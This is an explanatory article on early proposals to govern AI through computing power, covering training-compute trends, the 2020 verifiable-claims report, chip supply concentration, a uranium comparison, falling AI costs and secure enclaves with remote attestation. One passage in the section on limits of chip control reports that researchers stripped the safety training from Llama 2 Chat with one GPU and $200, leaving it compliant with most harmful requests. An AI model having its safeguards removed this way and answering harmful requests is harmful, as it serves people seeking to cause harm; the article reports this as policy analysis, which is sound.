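# Early proposals to govern AI through computing power, 2020 to 2022

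## What compute is and how it entered AI policy

Compute, short for computing power, means both the calculations that go into building and running an artificial intelligence (AI) system and the chips that perform them. Between 2020 and 2022, a fairly small group of researchers, universities and think tanks, mostly in the United States, Britain and Canada, began to treat compute as a way for outsiders to monitor, distribute or restrict AI development. Some wanted chips that could prove what software they were running. Others wanted developers to report how much compute a project had used, or wanted public money to buy compute for university researchers. Later proposals included rules that tighten as a model's compute grows, controls on who may buy advanced chips, and checks on whether countries are keeping to an agreement. People in the field now call these ideas compute governance, a name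 that became standard only after 2022.

Much of the early discussion goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, April 2020), which gave ten recommendations for making AI developers' claims easier to check, three of them about hardware. People in AI policy had by then been thinking about compute for about two years, largely because of one estimate of how fast its use was growing.

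### Training, running and the FLOP

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are very large sets of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, computers feed many examples through the network and repeatedly adjust the parameters to bring the output a little closer to the right answer. After training, the parameters normally stay fixed, and anyone with access can put in a new photograph or question and get a result. Engineers call this stage inference, or running the model.

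The unit for both stages is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. Training compute is a total, measured in FLOP, while a chip's speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Kilowatt-hours and kilowatts differ in the same way. The two are easy to confuse in older papers, some of which write "FLOPs" for the total and "FLOPS" for the rate.

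A worked example in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) shows how much more compute it takes to train a model than to run it once. Classifying one photograph with ResNet, an image-recognition network from 2015, takes one pass through the network, which is 11.4 billion multiply-and-add steps, or about 23 billion FLOP. A training pass takes three times as much computation, because the computer also has to work backwards through the network to find out which way to adjust each parameter. ResNet's developers trained it on 1.2 million images and went through the whole set 128 times. Training therefore took about 10^19 FLOP, as much as classifying about 460 million photographs.

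So a single training run needs far more chips, for far longer, than a single use of the trained model. But all the uses together can take more compute than training. OpenAI believed in 2018 that most neural-network compute already went to inference, or running trained models, and pointed out that a company with a large fleet of chips for inference could also use them for training.

When a network's design is not public, an analyst can estimate its training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, each chip's top speed, the training time and the fraction of top speed that the chips achieve in practice. Training AlexNet, the 2012 image recogniser that helped start the current boom in neural networks, took two graphics chips between five and six days. Each chip had a top speed of about 1.6 trillion FLOP/s. OpenAI assumed that the chips ran at a third of that speed and estimated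 the total at roughly 5 × 10^17 FLOP. The largest known training run listed by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, is that of xAI's Grok 4, a language model from 2025. It used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a billion times as much as AlexNet.

### Who owns the chips

Ordinary processors can do this arithmetic, but slowly. AI developers rely on accelerators, which are chips specialised for the work. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). In 2020 there were no good public figures on where these chips were. In the hardware chapter of *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage and his co-authors called it reasonable to assume that most were in data centres belonging to companies, governments or universities, with a smaller number in server rooms and desktop machines. They added that even large AI laboratories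 did some or all of their work on machines rented from cloud providers.

Better data now show a large shift towards companies. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), companies' share of the total performance of the AI supercomputers in its dataset rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The real shift may be larger, because companies publish less about their machines than public owners do. However, a public body that owns no supercomputer can still rent time on a private one. The large public share in 2019 also doesn't mean that university AI researchers had ample computing power. Although the US Department of Energy hosted the world's fastest supercomputer at the time, Brundage and colleagues thought the gap between industry and academia was clear.

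Among companies, ownership of AI compute is concentrated in the hyperscalers, the few firms that build data centres on the largest scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American hyperscalers own more than 70% of the world's AI compute: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Google alone owns about a quarter, equivalent to about five million of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five firms' combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Chinese companies held just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and any capacity they rent abroad.

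OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the best-known AI developers, own almost none of the compute they use. They get nearly all of it from cloud companies, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. According to Epoch AI, xAI, before SpaceX acquired it, was the only major company devoted purely to AI development that owned most of the compute it used. This matters for nearly every proposal about compute, because a duty on whoever owns the chips often falls on a different company than a duty on whoever trains the model.

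### How fast training compute has grown

In May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, published an estimate of growth in AI training compute that drew attention. They plotted the compute used to train 15 well-known systems, from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program of 2017. The compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a rise of more than 300,000-fold. (The first version gave 3.5 months, as AI Impacts, a research group, recorded.) Moore's law, the rule of thumb that transistor counts on chips double about every two years, would have produced a sevenfold rise over the same period. Better chips explained part of the difference, but most of it came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and their employers being willing to pay for them.

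OpenAI immediately concluded that work on safety and malicious use had to start now, because capabilities might grow this quickly. In a later addendum, it extended the data back to 1959, found a doubling time of about two years before 2012, and urged policymakers to consider more funding for academic AI research, since some of that research was becoming too expensive. Compute thus entered policy as a reason to prepare for advances in AI and to fund research, and nobody at OpenAI was yet proposing to restrict it.

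Compute was appealing partly because it could be counted, but people disagreed, and to a degree still do, about how much can be inferred from its growth about the growth of AI. OpenAI named algorithms and data as the other two drivers of progress, and appended a list of important results that had needed only modest compute. Brundage and colleagues noted that experts disagreed about compute's importance, and cited the computer scientist Rich Sutton and the roboticist Rodney Brooks as holding different views.

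The 3.4-month figure did not last. Alex Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, argued that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI published it. He counted less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, whereas the earlier rate implied about ten. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero. Later that year, Lennart Heim (2021) estimated a doubling time of 6.2 months, using 45 systems from 2012 to mid-2021. His estimate appeared in *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts he wrote during a research fellowship at Stanford.

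Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) published a larger study, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, covering 123 milestone systems dating back to 1952. Training compute doubled roughly every 20 months until about 2010, close to Moore's law, and about every six months after that. They also saw a separate group of very large models from big companies, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015. Training compute for this group began two to three orders of magnitude above the rest and doubled about every ten months.

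That jump partly explains why the earlier estimates disagreed so badly. OpenAI fitted one line through a small sample that climbed from ordinary systems to the first very large ones, and got a steep line, while Lyzhov started from the top of the jump and got a nearly flat one. Sevilla and colleagues admitted that their two-group account also has a weakness, because they picked the members of the large-scale group by intuition and justified the choice afterwards. The group had only 16 models, the interval around its ten-month figure ran from 7.7 to 17.1 months, and they acknowledged that the apparent slowdown might be noise.

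The apparent slowdown in compute growth was probably noise, or at least temporary. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval: four to six times), doubling every 5.2 months. For a wider set of notable models going back to 2010, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives 4.4 times a year. The earlier estimates that compute doubles about every six months have held up well.

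Small differences in doubling time make large differences in how much compute grows. If compute doubles every *d* months, it grows over two years by a factor of 2^(24/*d*). That factor is about 133 for a doubling time of 3.4 months (about seven doublings) and about 15 for 6.2 months (fewer than four doublings).

| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | | 24 months | 2× |
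| OpenAI | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | about 133× |
| Lyzhov | 2018–2020 | over 24 months | under 2× |
| Heim | 2012–mid-2021 | 6.2 months | about 15× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, regular models | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | about 19× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, largest models | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | about 5× |
| Epoch AI, frontier language models | since 2020 | 5.2 months | about 25× |

Over four years, training compute would grow about 18,000-fold at OpenAI's rate and 210-fold at Heim's. Anyone who had used the 2018 figure to budget for university computing over that period would have overestimated growth by a factor of more than 80. The slower rate is still extremely fast, and most of it comes from higher spending. Epoch AI finds that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year, while the performance a dollar buys in AI chips grows about 1.5-fold. Multiplying the two gives roughly the fivefold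 annual growth.

### The 2020 report on verifiable claims

The document that turned this interest into specific proposals grew out of an April 2019 workshop in San Francisco, where some 35 people from universities, industry laboratories and civil society groups discussed how AI developers could earn trust. During the writing that followed, the organisers narrowed the subject from trust to claims that others can check, partly because reviewers pushed for a tighter scope. They also acknowledged that the workshop had lacked diversity, including geographic and political diversity.

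Fifty-nine people from 30 institutions put their names to the report. The institutions included companies (OpenAI, Google and Intel), universities such as Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Montreal, and think tanks such as the RAND Corporation and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Two of the five lead authors worked at OpenAI, one of the companies whose claims the proposals would help to test, and a third had done part of the work while there. According to a note on the title page, contributors other than the lead authors did not necessarily agree with everything in the report. The report as a whole did not go through formal peer review.

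By 2020 many AI organisations had adopted ethics principles. Critics had begun to accuse some of them of "ethics washing", because the principles were not binding and outsiders could rarely tell whether a company was following its own. Brundage and colleagues compared AI with air travel, where passengers rely on the laws, norms and institutions behind an aircraft and would hardly be satisfied with the manufacturer's publicity. They wanted AI developers to make verifiable claims, which they defined as falsifiable statements that can be assessed using evidence and argument, a looser standard than mathematical proof. A regulator might need such claims to trace the steps that led to a self-driving car's accident, and a developer might need them to know whether a competitor was cutting corners.

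They sorted their ten mechanisms under three headings:

- Institutions: audits by third parties; red-team exercises, in which people deliberately look for ways to misuse or break a system; rewards for finding bias and safety flaws; and the sharing of information about incidents.
- Software: audit trails that record how developers built and used a system; interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model; and methods of machine learning that protect private data.
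- Hardware: security features for AI chips, precise measurement of the compute behind a project, and compute for academic researchers.

The hardware group belongs in a document about checking claims because computers can produce evidence of what they are doing, and because checkers may need computers of their own. None of its three recommendations would have limited how much compute anyone could use. One called on industry and academia to work together, another called on at least one AI laboratory to run a trial, and the third asked government funding bodies for money.

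The lead authors were modest about what this could achieve. Narrow properties of a system are easier to verify than broad ones such as safety, but the public usually cares about the broad ones. People may not check a claim even when they can. If someone does expose a false claim, the people it harmed may lack the power to force a correction, so the lead authors thought regulation would still be necessary.

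### From a research cloud to chip controls

They were not the first to write about hardware and AI policy. Tim Hwang, who took part in the 2019 workshop, had published a paper in 2018 on computational power and the social impact of AI. OpenAI had already asked Congress for more academic funding, and had proposed to the US standards agency, NIST, dedicated compute clusters on which academia and industry could together test the safety of AI systems. From 2020 the proposals came more quickly:

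- March 2020: In Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource* (2020), John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University call for a US government-led task force to establish a National Research Cloud, which would give academics affordable compute and access to government data. Leaders of 22 universities support the effort.
- April 2020: Brundage and colleagues publish their report.
- April 2020 to January 2021: CSET publishes papers by Saif Khan and colleagues on what AI chips are and on the supply chain that produces them.
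- June 2021: Anderljung and Carlier (2021), in *Some AI Governance Research Ideas*, collect suggestions from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group then at Oxford. Under the heading "Compute Governance ideas" they list public compute funds, the role of compute providers and China's access to advanced chips.
- Autumn 2021: Heim's series presents compute governance as a subfield of AI governance and credits Anderljung and Carlier with the argument that compute may be easier to govern than talent, ideas or data.
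- October 2022: The US government restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them.

Some of the same names appear across these papers. Khan and Markus Anderljung both co-wrote the 2020 report, which had 59 authors and cited Etchemendy and Li in support of its recommendation on academic compute. Over about two and a half years, the emphasis shifted from helping more people get compute towards keeping some people from getting it, though the order of events does not show that any of these papers led to the export controls. Heim described his series as exploratory, and already reported more agreement on restricting access for "less cautious actors" than on most other goals in AI governance. In a footnote, he wrote that governments were somewhat likely to tighten export rules on AI hardware within the next decades, and the first major tightening came about a year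 later.

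## Why computing power looked easier to govern than data, ideas or people

Most proposals to monitor or restrict compute rest on one argument:

1. Developing the most advanced AI systems takes a great deal of compute.
2. Compute comes from physical chips, which people can find and count, and which only one party can use at a time.
3. Very few firms supply those chips.
4. A government can therefore find out who has a lot of compute, and can withhold it, in a way that it cannot with code, data or ideas.

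The conclusion is only that compute is easier to govern than the data, algorithms and skilled people that also go into an AI system. Compute may still be hard to govern. The conclusion is also about what governments can do, so someone could accept every step of the argument and still think governments should leave compute alone.

### From an appendix to the name of a field

An early version of the argument is in an appendix to the 2020 report on verifiable claims. Brundage and colleagues were discussing whether countries could agree to limit military AI, particularly lethal autonomous weapons, and how each could check on the others. They wrote that, among the inputs to AI, hardware is "uniquely governable, at least in principle". A chip can perform only a finite, known number of operations per second, and making it requires physical materials that others can count, track and inspect, whereas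 ideas, data, code and trained models are very easy to copy. They therefore thought that some of the tools countries already use for physical goods, such as export controls and on-site inspections, might work for chips and robots.

In a footnote, they called the discussion exploratory, warned of major practical challenges, and said they wanted to encourage creative thinking and had no ready solution. They did not know what hardware-based checks on military AI would look like. Their one example was a bottleneck in the manufacture of autonomous weapons, which is very different from monitoring who trains a language model.

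By June 2021 the argument had moved from weapons to AI in general. Anderljung's own entry in the list of research ideas he compiled with Carlier called compute a very promising "node" for AI governance, meaning a point at which to intervene. He thought compute was easier to govern than talent, ideas or data because it takes up space and uses energy, which makes it easier to detect, and because its supply chain is very concentrated. He wrote more cautiously that powerful systems were likely to need massive amounts of compute in the near term, especially if the scaling hypothesis proved correct, which holds that models keep getting more capable as developers make them bigger and train them with more compute. Besides CSET's work on the chip supply chain, he cited an unpublished paper by Shahar Avin and a forthcoming one by Miles Brundage, both lead authors on the 2020 report, so the argument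 was evidently circulating in drafts before much of it was published.

Heim added detail in October 2021, in the third part of his series on compute. Supercomputer centres the size of football fields were already normal, and they needed a lot of energy and cooling water. A few cloud providers held much of the world's compute, and some of the best hardware, such as Google's TPUs, could only be rented. In his conclusion, he added that compute is much easier to quantify than data or algorithmic progress.

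In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) turned these reasons into the formula that people in the field now repeat, that compute is detectable, excludable (its holder can keep other people from using it) and quantifiable, and that its supply chain is extremely concentrated. They credited Tim Hwang's 2018 paper as among the first to draw attention to the subject. Brundage, Avin and Anderljung were among the nineteen authors, so the formula came from much the same group of people as the earlier versions. Five of the nineteen gave OpenAI as their affiliation. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged this in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a plain-language summary of the paper, and said it was healthy for readers to suspect a bias towards AI developers.

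Both 2021 texts used the term "compute governance", and it spread with the argument. By June 2023 compute governance was Heim's job at GovAI, and the term appeared in the title of a podcast interview for a general audience, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). By 2024 the term covered much more than tracking and withholding chips. Heim and colleagues defined it as using compute as a lever to pursue AI policy goals, including supporting domestic industry and competing with other countries. By that definition, governments had practised compute governance for years. Sastry and colleagues counted subsidies for chip factories, compute for researchers, export controls and reporting rules as compute governance, and mentioned the long-standing supercomputer programmes of the United States, China and Russia.

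### Detecting, withholding and counting

The largest machines are the easiest to detect. In early 2024, according to Sastry and colleagues, an AI supercomputer had tens of thousands of chips and drew up to dozens of megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American homes. Amazon's cloud division had just announced one with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A standard Nvidia system holds eight of these chips and draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the 2,500 systems needed to hold 20,000 would draw over 25 megawatts, not counting storage, networking or cooling. In 2023, only around 140 data centres in the world were above 100 megawatts. Buildings of that size are visible on satellite images, but the images do not show what the computers inside are doing. Most large data centres run mainly ordinary software, and a government that wanted to hide one might put it underground or inside another industrial site.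 To learn which models a data centre is training or running, a regulator would need the owner to monitor its customers and report on them, which raises privacy problems.

Withholding compute is simple in principle, because whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A chip also has finite capacity, so the share one customer is using is not available to anyone else. Neither is true of a published algorithm. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

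Chips have measurable speeds, memory sizes and connection speeds, so someone who knows how many of each type are in a cluster can estimate what it could train. Nobody can measure talent nearly as well. Citation counts, for example, favour older researchers and vary from field to field. Sastry and colleagues also argued that governments should not treat talent like hardware, because people's rights to privacy and to freedom of thought and association properly limit how governments may control them.

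Compute has become harder to measure since the early proposals. FLOP/s is a poor guide to how well a chip runs current models, because memory and the links between chips also matter. In November 2026, a new index that includes both showed that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent findings. Compute capacity measured as arithmetic alone grew 2.6-fold. A regulator who tracked only FLOP/s would have underestimated the growth in useful capacity by a factor of nearly two.

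Sastry and colleagues rated each input to AI as high, medium or low for detectability, excludability, quantifiability and concentration of supply. Compute scored high on all four, while data, algorithms and talent scored high on none. These ratings are their judgements, not measurements. They also rated trained models, which scored low for detectability. A model's weights (its parameters) fit in a file that people can copy, share or steal, and running a single copy takes few chips. The argument for governing compute therefore applies mainly to training. A government has a fair chance of finding the data centre that is training a dangerous model, but it may be unable to find all the copies once people are using it.

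The properties that let a government control computing power would also help it abuse that control. Sastry and colleagues worried about surveillance of what people do on computers, leaks of trade secrets from regulators, costs to the economy, and too much power in the hands of whoever allocates the chips. Their main safeguard was to exclude consumer devices and small-scale computing. That would exempt nearly all chips, since they estimated that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

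### Chips and uranium

In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compared compute with uranium, which governments have tried harder to track than any other material. Mining companies extract uranium ore and process it into a powder called yellowcake, which enrichment plants turn into low-enriched uranium for power stations or highly enriched uranium for bombs. In AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train models, some of which may be worryingly capable. Both processes are long, difficult and expensive, and both depend on an input that few people can make.

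The two sequences do not match exactly, as the appendix acknowledges. Uranium is the material an enrichment plant processes, while a chip is part of the machinery, closer to the centrifuges that spin to enrich the uranium. A data centre is closer to the plant itself.

| Property | Uranium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | Civilian and military, within a fairly narrow range | Civilian and military, across a very wide range |
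| Measure of quality | Level of enrichment | Speed, or operations per watt |
| Number of suppliers | 6 to 59 makers for each type of related equipment on the international control list | A single company at some steps |
| Detection in transit | Radiation helps to reveal it at ports and borders | No radiation, so harder to spot |
| Inspection | Inspectors can match radiation to the exact material | Inspectors would have to rely on serial numbers, records, site visits and satellite images |
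| What a leak of information gives away | Weapon designs, often not enough to build a bomb | Model weights, which a moderately skilled person can use |

The comparison is encouraging on the number of suppliers, and so is the record of nuclear controls. Governments and the International Atomic Energy Agency track who produces nuclear material and where it goes, supported by inspections, remote monitoring and export controls. Few countries have acquired nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group has used one. Sastry and colleagues gave the controls some of the credit and called them a proof of concept. But North Korea built up its arsenal partly through illegal supply networks. The nuclear system also took decades to develop, mostly in response to crises, whereas those who want to govern compute hope to have rules in place before one.

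The nuclear comparison is weakest for model weights. A person who steals the design of a nuclear weapon still needs enriched uranium, but a person who downloads a model's weights already has the result of the compute used to train it and needs only enough hardware to run it. Sastry and colleagues saw this as a serious threat to any attempt to control the spread of AI through chips, and as a reason for strong cybersecurity and for acting before dangerous weights are widely available.

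In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Heim described an international "compute bank", modelled on proposals for a nuclear fuel bank, in which a new agency would manage a set of data centres and decide who could use them. He offered it as the most extreme version of the idea.

Compute also differs from enriched uranium because the amount needed for a given AI capability falls every year, while physics largely determines how much uranium a bomb needs.

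### Where control of chips would not be enough

There is good evidence that advanced AI takes a lot of compute. Researchers have found scaling laws, which describe how a model's error on its training task, such as predicting the next word of a text, falls along a smooth curve as compute, data and model size increase. The curve does not always predict when a model will acquire a particular skill, but developers have found the overall improvement reliable enough to keep buying more chips. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still calls growth in compute the key to AI progress.

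In his 2021 entry, Anderljung wrote that good compute governance would probably not be enough where small amounts of compute can do a lot of harm, where people can spread compute so widely that nobody can trace it, or where most of the harm comes from governments that are self-sufficient in compute.

Some capable models take little compute to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than human experts can, took fewer than 10^23 FLOP, about one five-thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. AlphaFold 2 is a useful scientific tool, but a model of similar size could in principle help someone design a pathogen, and Heim and colleagues conceded that a compute limit low enough to cover such a model would also cover many harmless ones. Changing an existing model can take even less compute. Sastry and colleagues described an experiment in which researchers used one GPU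 and $200 to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, whose weights Meta had published. The altered model complied with the vast majority of harmful requests.

Ordinary hardware can also run models not far behind the best. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less on several measures. Control of large clusters might have prevented or delayed the training of these models, but it could do very little once the weights were public.

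If developers can split a training run across several smaller data centres, this weakens the case for detection more than the rest of the argument, because finding the largest data centres reveals less. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues considered it technically infeasible to train a model on a huge number of scattered gaming chips, but they knew of no fundamental reason it would remain so. A developer who spreads out a run still needs at least as many FLOP, and somebody still has to own or rent the chips.

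The last of Anderljung's exceptions, governments that supply themselves, depends on how good their own chips are. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia uses the company's own Ascend chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it had 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That is well short of the frontier but still a very large computer, and withholding foreign chips gives China more reason to improve its own. A country without any chip industry would be far more exposed to such restrictions. A government that controls compute within its own borders can also always exempt itself.

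### What falling costs do to a fixed limit

The objection best supported by data is that AI keeps getting cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five standard tests, covering mathematics, science and games of skill, had fallen about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. For example, in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science at about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for about 0.04 cents per question.

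If the cost of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year, it falls 169-fold (13^2) over two years. Suppose a worrying use of AI costs just over $1 million, and a government caps a group's spending on AI at $1 million to keep that use out of reach. Two years later the same use costs about $5,900, and the government would have to cut the cap to that level to have the same effect. If it left the cap at $1 million, the group could buy what had once cost $169 million.

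A limit that starts at the frontier would weaken even faster, because costs fall most steeply when a level of performance is new. Roodman and Bye estimate that costs fall 66% per quarter at first, slowing to 32% after two years. If the rate slows evenly over that period, a score that models first reach today will cost about 350 times less in two years.

These figures are in dollars, however, and most limits on compute are in FLOP, so the part of the fall in cost that comes from cheaper hardware makes no difference to those limits. The performance that a dollar buys in AI chips grows about 1.5-fold a year, or 2.25-fold over two years. Dividing 169 by 2.25 leaves a factor of about 75 for everything else. Some of that comes from smaller models and better algorithms, which reduce the computation needed, and some of it is commercial. Roodman and Bye suggested that companies can charge a premium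 for a new capability until competitors catch up, and one reader pointed out that investors are covering some AI companies' losses, which keeps prices low. The FLOP needed to reach a given score have therefore probably fallen by less than 75-fold in two years, but the exact figure can't be calculated from prices alone.

A second mismatch is that Roodman and Bye measured the cost of running models, while the best-known compute limits apply to training. The training compute needed for a given capability is also falling because algorithms are improving, but not necessarily at the same rate. Developers can even lower the cost of running a model by making it smaller and using more compute to train it.

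Estimates of the fall in price also vary widely from test to test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier findings of a 24.5-fold annual fall on one set of mathematics problems and a 3.23-fold annual fall on another. Over two years, prices would fall about 600-fold at the first rate and 10-fold at the second. A fixed limit weakens quickly even at the slower rate, so the uncertainty mainly affects how often a regulator would have to revise the limit. Sastry and colleagues recommended a review at least once a year.

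### The reply from the frontier

Defenders of compute governance accept that the cost of matching an existing model falls, but reply that the best systems will still need the most compute. Sastry and colleagues distinguished between absolute and relative capability. Matching GPT-4, one of the leading models of 2023, takes less compute every year, but building a model better than all others takes more. As long as extra compute keeps producing better models, only a few developers will be able to afford to build the most capable ones, and governments can regulate those developers through their need for chips.

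The spending figures fit this so far, as cheaper AI has not reduced the number of chips the leading developers need. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. Training compute for frontier language models is also still growing about fivefold a year.

Growth like this cannot last indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. Three more years at that rate would take it from $40 billion to over $2.5 trillion a year, far more than any company now earns. Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that their reply would weaken if scaling became less effective, and cited work by Andrew Lohn, who had taken part in the 2019 workshop. If the leading developers can no longer extend their lead by buying more chips, falling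 costs will let others catch up, and a regulator will have more developers to watch.

The reply also covers only dangers that appear first in the most capable model, whose developer will be one of a few and will need an enormous number of chips. Other dangers begin at a fixed level of capability. A model good enough to help someone make a biological weapon will still be good enough five years later, when far more people can afford to train one like it. Better models in other hands might help with defence, but they would not make the older model harmless.

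For dangers of this kind, Sastry and colleagues suggested that control over compute may affect when people get a capability more than whether they get it. Governments and developers would have to use the delay to prepare, partly by using the large computers they can govern to build defences against misuse of computers too small to govern. The length of the delay depends on what people need the compute for. Wiblin and Harris thought it might be a decade or two before someone could train a dangerous model on a home computer. The one-year lag on consumer chips is a better guide to how soon people could run a model whose weights are already public.

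## Security features built into chips

A model's weights are easy to copy, so it matters whether the machines that run the model can keep them secret. When the 2020 report on verifiable claims was published, some ordinary processors could already hide a program and its data from everyone else with access to the machine, and could send a remote customer evidence that they were doing so. The first hardware recommendation in the report, by Brundage and colleagues, was to bring similar protection to the chips used for AI. Researchers and legislators have since taken up the same technology as a way for governments to find out where a chip is and what its owner is doing with it.

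### How an enclave works

On most computers, whoever controls the operating system can read everything in memory. A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is an isolated part of a processor. A program inside the enclave can use its own data as normal, but the processor blocks every other program, including the operating system, from reading that data. Some processors also encrypt the enclave's data before sending it to the memory chips, so anyone who inspects the memory sees only scrambled data. iPhones that unlock by face recognition store data about the owner's face in an enclave.

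Hynes, Cheng and Song (2018), in *Efficient Deep Learning on Multi-Source Private Data*, gave the example of clinics in different places that want to train a model together on their patients' records. The clinics may not show the records to each other, or to the cloud company whose machine they rent. An enclave could hold the records during training, but the clinics cannot see the machine, and they need some reason to believe that the enclave is real and is running the program they agreed on. Remote attestation gives them one:

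1. The chip holds a secret key. A matching public key, which anyone may have, can check signatures that the secret key makes but cannot make new ones.
2. When the program loads, the processor computes its hash, a short string of digits that would come out differently if somebody had changed a single character of the program. Engineers call this the measurement.
3. The chip signs the measurement with the secret key and sends both to the clinic.
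4. The clinic checks the signature with the public key. If it is valid, the measurement came from that chip and nobody altered it on the way.
5. The clinic compares the measurement with a reference value, the hash of its own copy of the program. If the two match, it opens an encrypted connection to the enclave and sends the records.

The clinic now has to trust the maker of the chip instead of the cloud company. Hynes and colleagues used Intel's SGX enclaves, for which Intel assigns each processor its keys. They admitted that trusting Intel was a strong assumption.

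Attestation also shows only which program is running. If the clinics had agreed on a program that leaked their records, its hash would still match, so somebody has to read the code first. *Citadel* (2021), a paper on training models with SGX, calls such checks essential for any code that handles the data directly. Hynes and colleagues tried to make the code manageable to read by limiting the core of their system to about 1,500 lines. The usual approach would have meant trusting more than 100,000 lines.

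Brundage and colleagues saw uses for these features beyond protecting private data. A customer might use them to check that a cloud service was running the model it advertised, not a less powerful one that was cheaper to run.

### What AI chips lacked in 2020

By 2020 enclaves were fairly common on general-purpose processors, but Brundage and colleagues found none on specialised AI accelerators. Unlike most people today, they counted GPUs as commodity hardware (standard products on public sale) rather than specialised chips. Their example of a specialised chip was Google's TPU. Researchers had already demonstrated machine learning with enclaves on CPUs (a computer's central processors) and GPUs, but the practice was immature. Brundage and colleagues also wanted enclaves on GPUs to become more practical.

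"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) recommended that industry and academia work together on security features for AI accelerators, although such cooperation can raise competition law questions when the companies are rivals. Failing that, it recommended that they agree on good practice for existing secure hardware. This could include rules for sending the heaviest calculations to an accelerator without an enclave while keeping the data private.

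They saw particular promise in one possible guarantee, that a model would never leave a chip. A chip with the right security features and some form of remote attestation might be able to prove this. A developer could then let a customer run a model on the customer's own premises without handing over a copy, which would help with the problem of untraceable copies. But some models were already too large for one machine in 2020, and for those the guarantee would have to cover a group of chips and the connections between them.

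### What the protection cost

For evidence of how enclaves affect performance, Brundage and colleagues cited Myelin, a system that Hynes and colleagues had built at the University of California, Berkeley. Myelin trained ResNet-32, a small image-recognition network, inside an SGX enclave on an Intel CPU. Each epoch, or complete pass through the training images, took 12.9 minutes, compared with 12.3 minutes on a CPU without the enclave. The network's final accuracy was 90.8%, compared with 92.4% without the enclave.

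Differential privacy, not the enclave, caused the network's lower accuracy in those figures. Myelin used this separate privacy measure, which adds random noise during training, to limit how much the finished model can reveal about any one record. Without the noise, the network was exactly as accurate inside the enclave as outside it, and so was VGG9, the second network in the experiment.

| Network | Protection | Minutes per epoch | Accuracy |
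|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | None | 12.3 | 92.4% |
| ResNet-32 | Enclave | 11.4 | 92.4% |
| ResNet-32 | Enclave and noise | 12.9 | 90.8% |
| VGG9 | None | 6.12 | 89.5% |
| VGG9 | Enclave | 6.68 | 89.5% |
| VGG9 | Enclave and noise | 6.68 | 84.4% |

Training took 5% longer for ResNet-32 and 9% longer for VGG9. Oddly, ResNet-32 trained faster in the enclave without noise than with no protection. Myelin generated its own optimised code for each network, so the timings probably depended partly on the quality of that code.

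These results are close to a best case. The training set was 50,000 images of only 32 by 32 pixels, and Myelin's programs were small enough to fit in the enclave's memory. *Citadel* reports that SGX slows programs by a factor of two to three, because data is encrypted on the way to and from memory, and the slowdown for a larger model would probably be closer to that. The bigger problem was that the enclaves ran on CPUs. A developer who gave up accelerators to use an enclave would lose far more speed from the switch than from the enclave itself.

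Pairing an enclave with an unprotected GPU did not obviously help. Hynes and colleagues compared Myelin with Slalom, a system that used this pairing. Slalom classified 35.7 images a second, and Myelin classified 35.1 on a CPU alone. Gazelle, which used cryptography instead of special hardware to keep the data private, classified 0.08 images a second. Myelin classified 1,111 with the same network, about 14,000 times as many.

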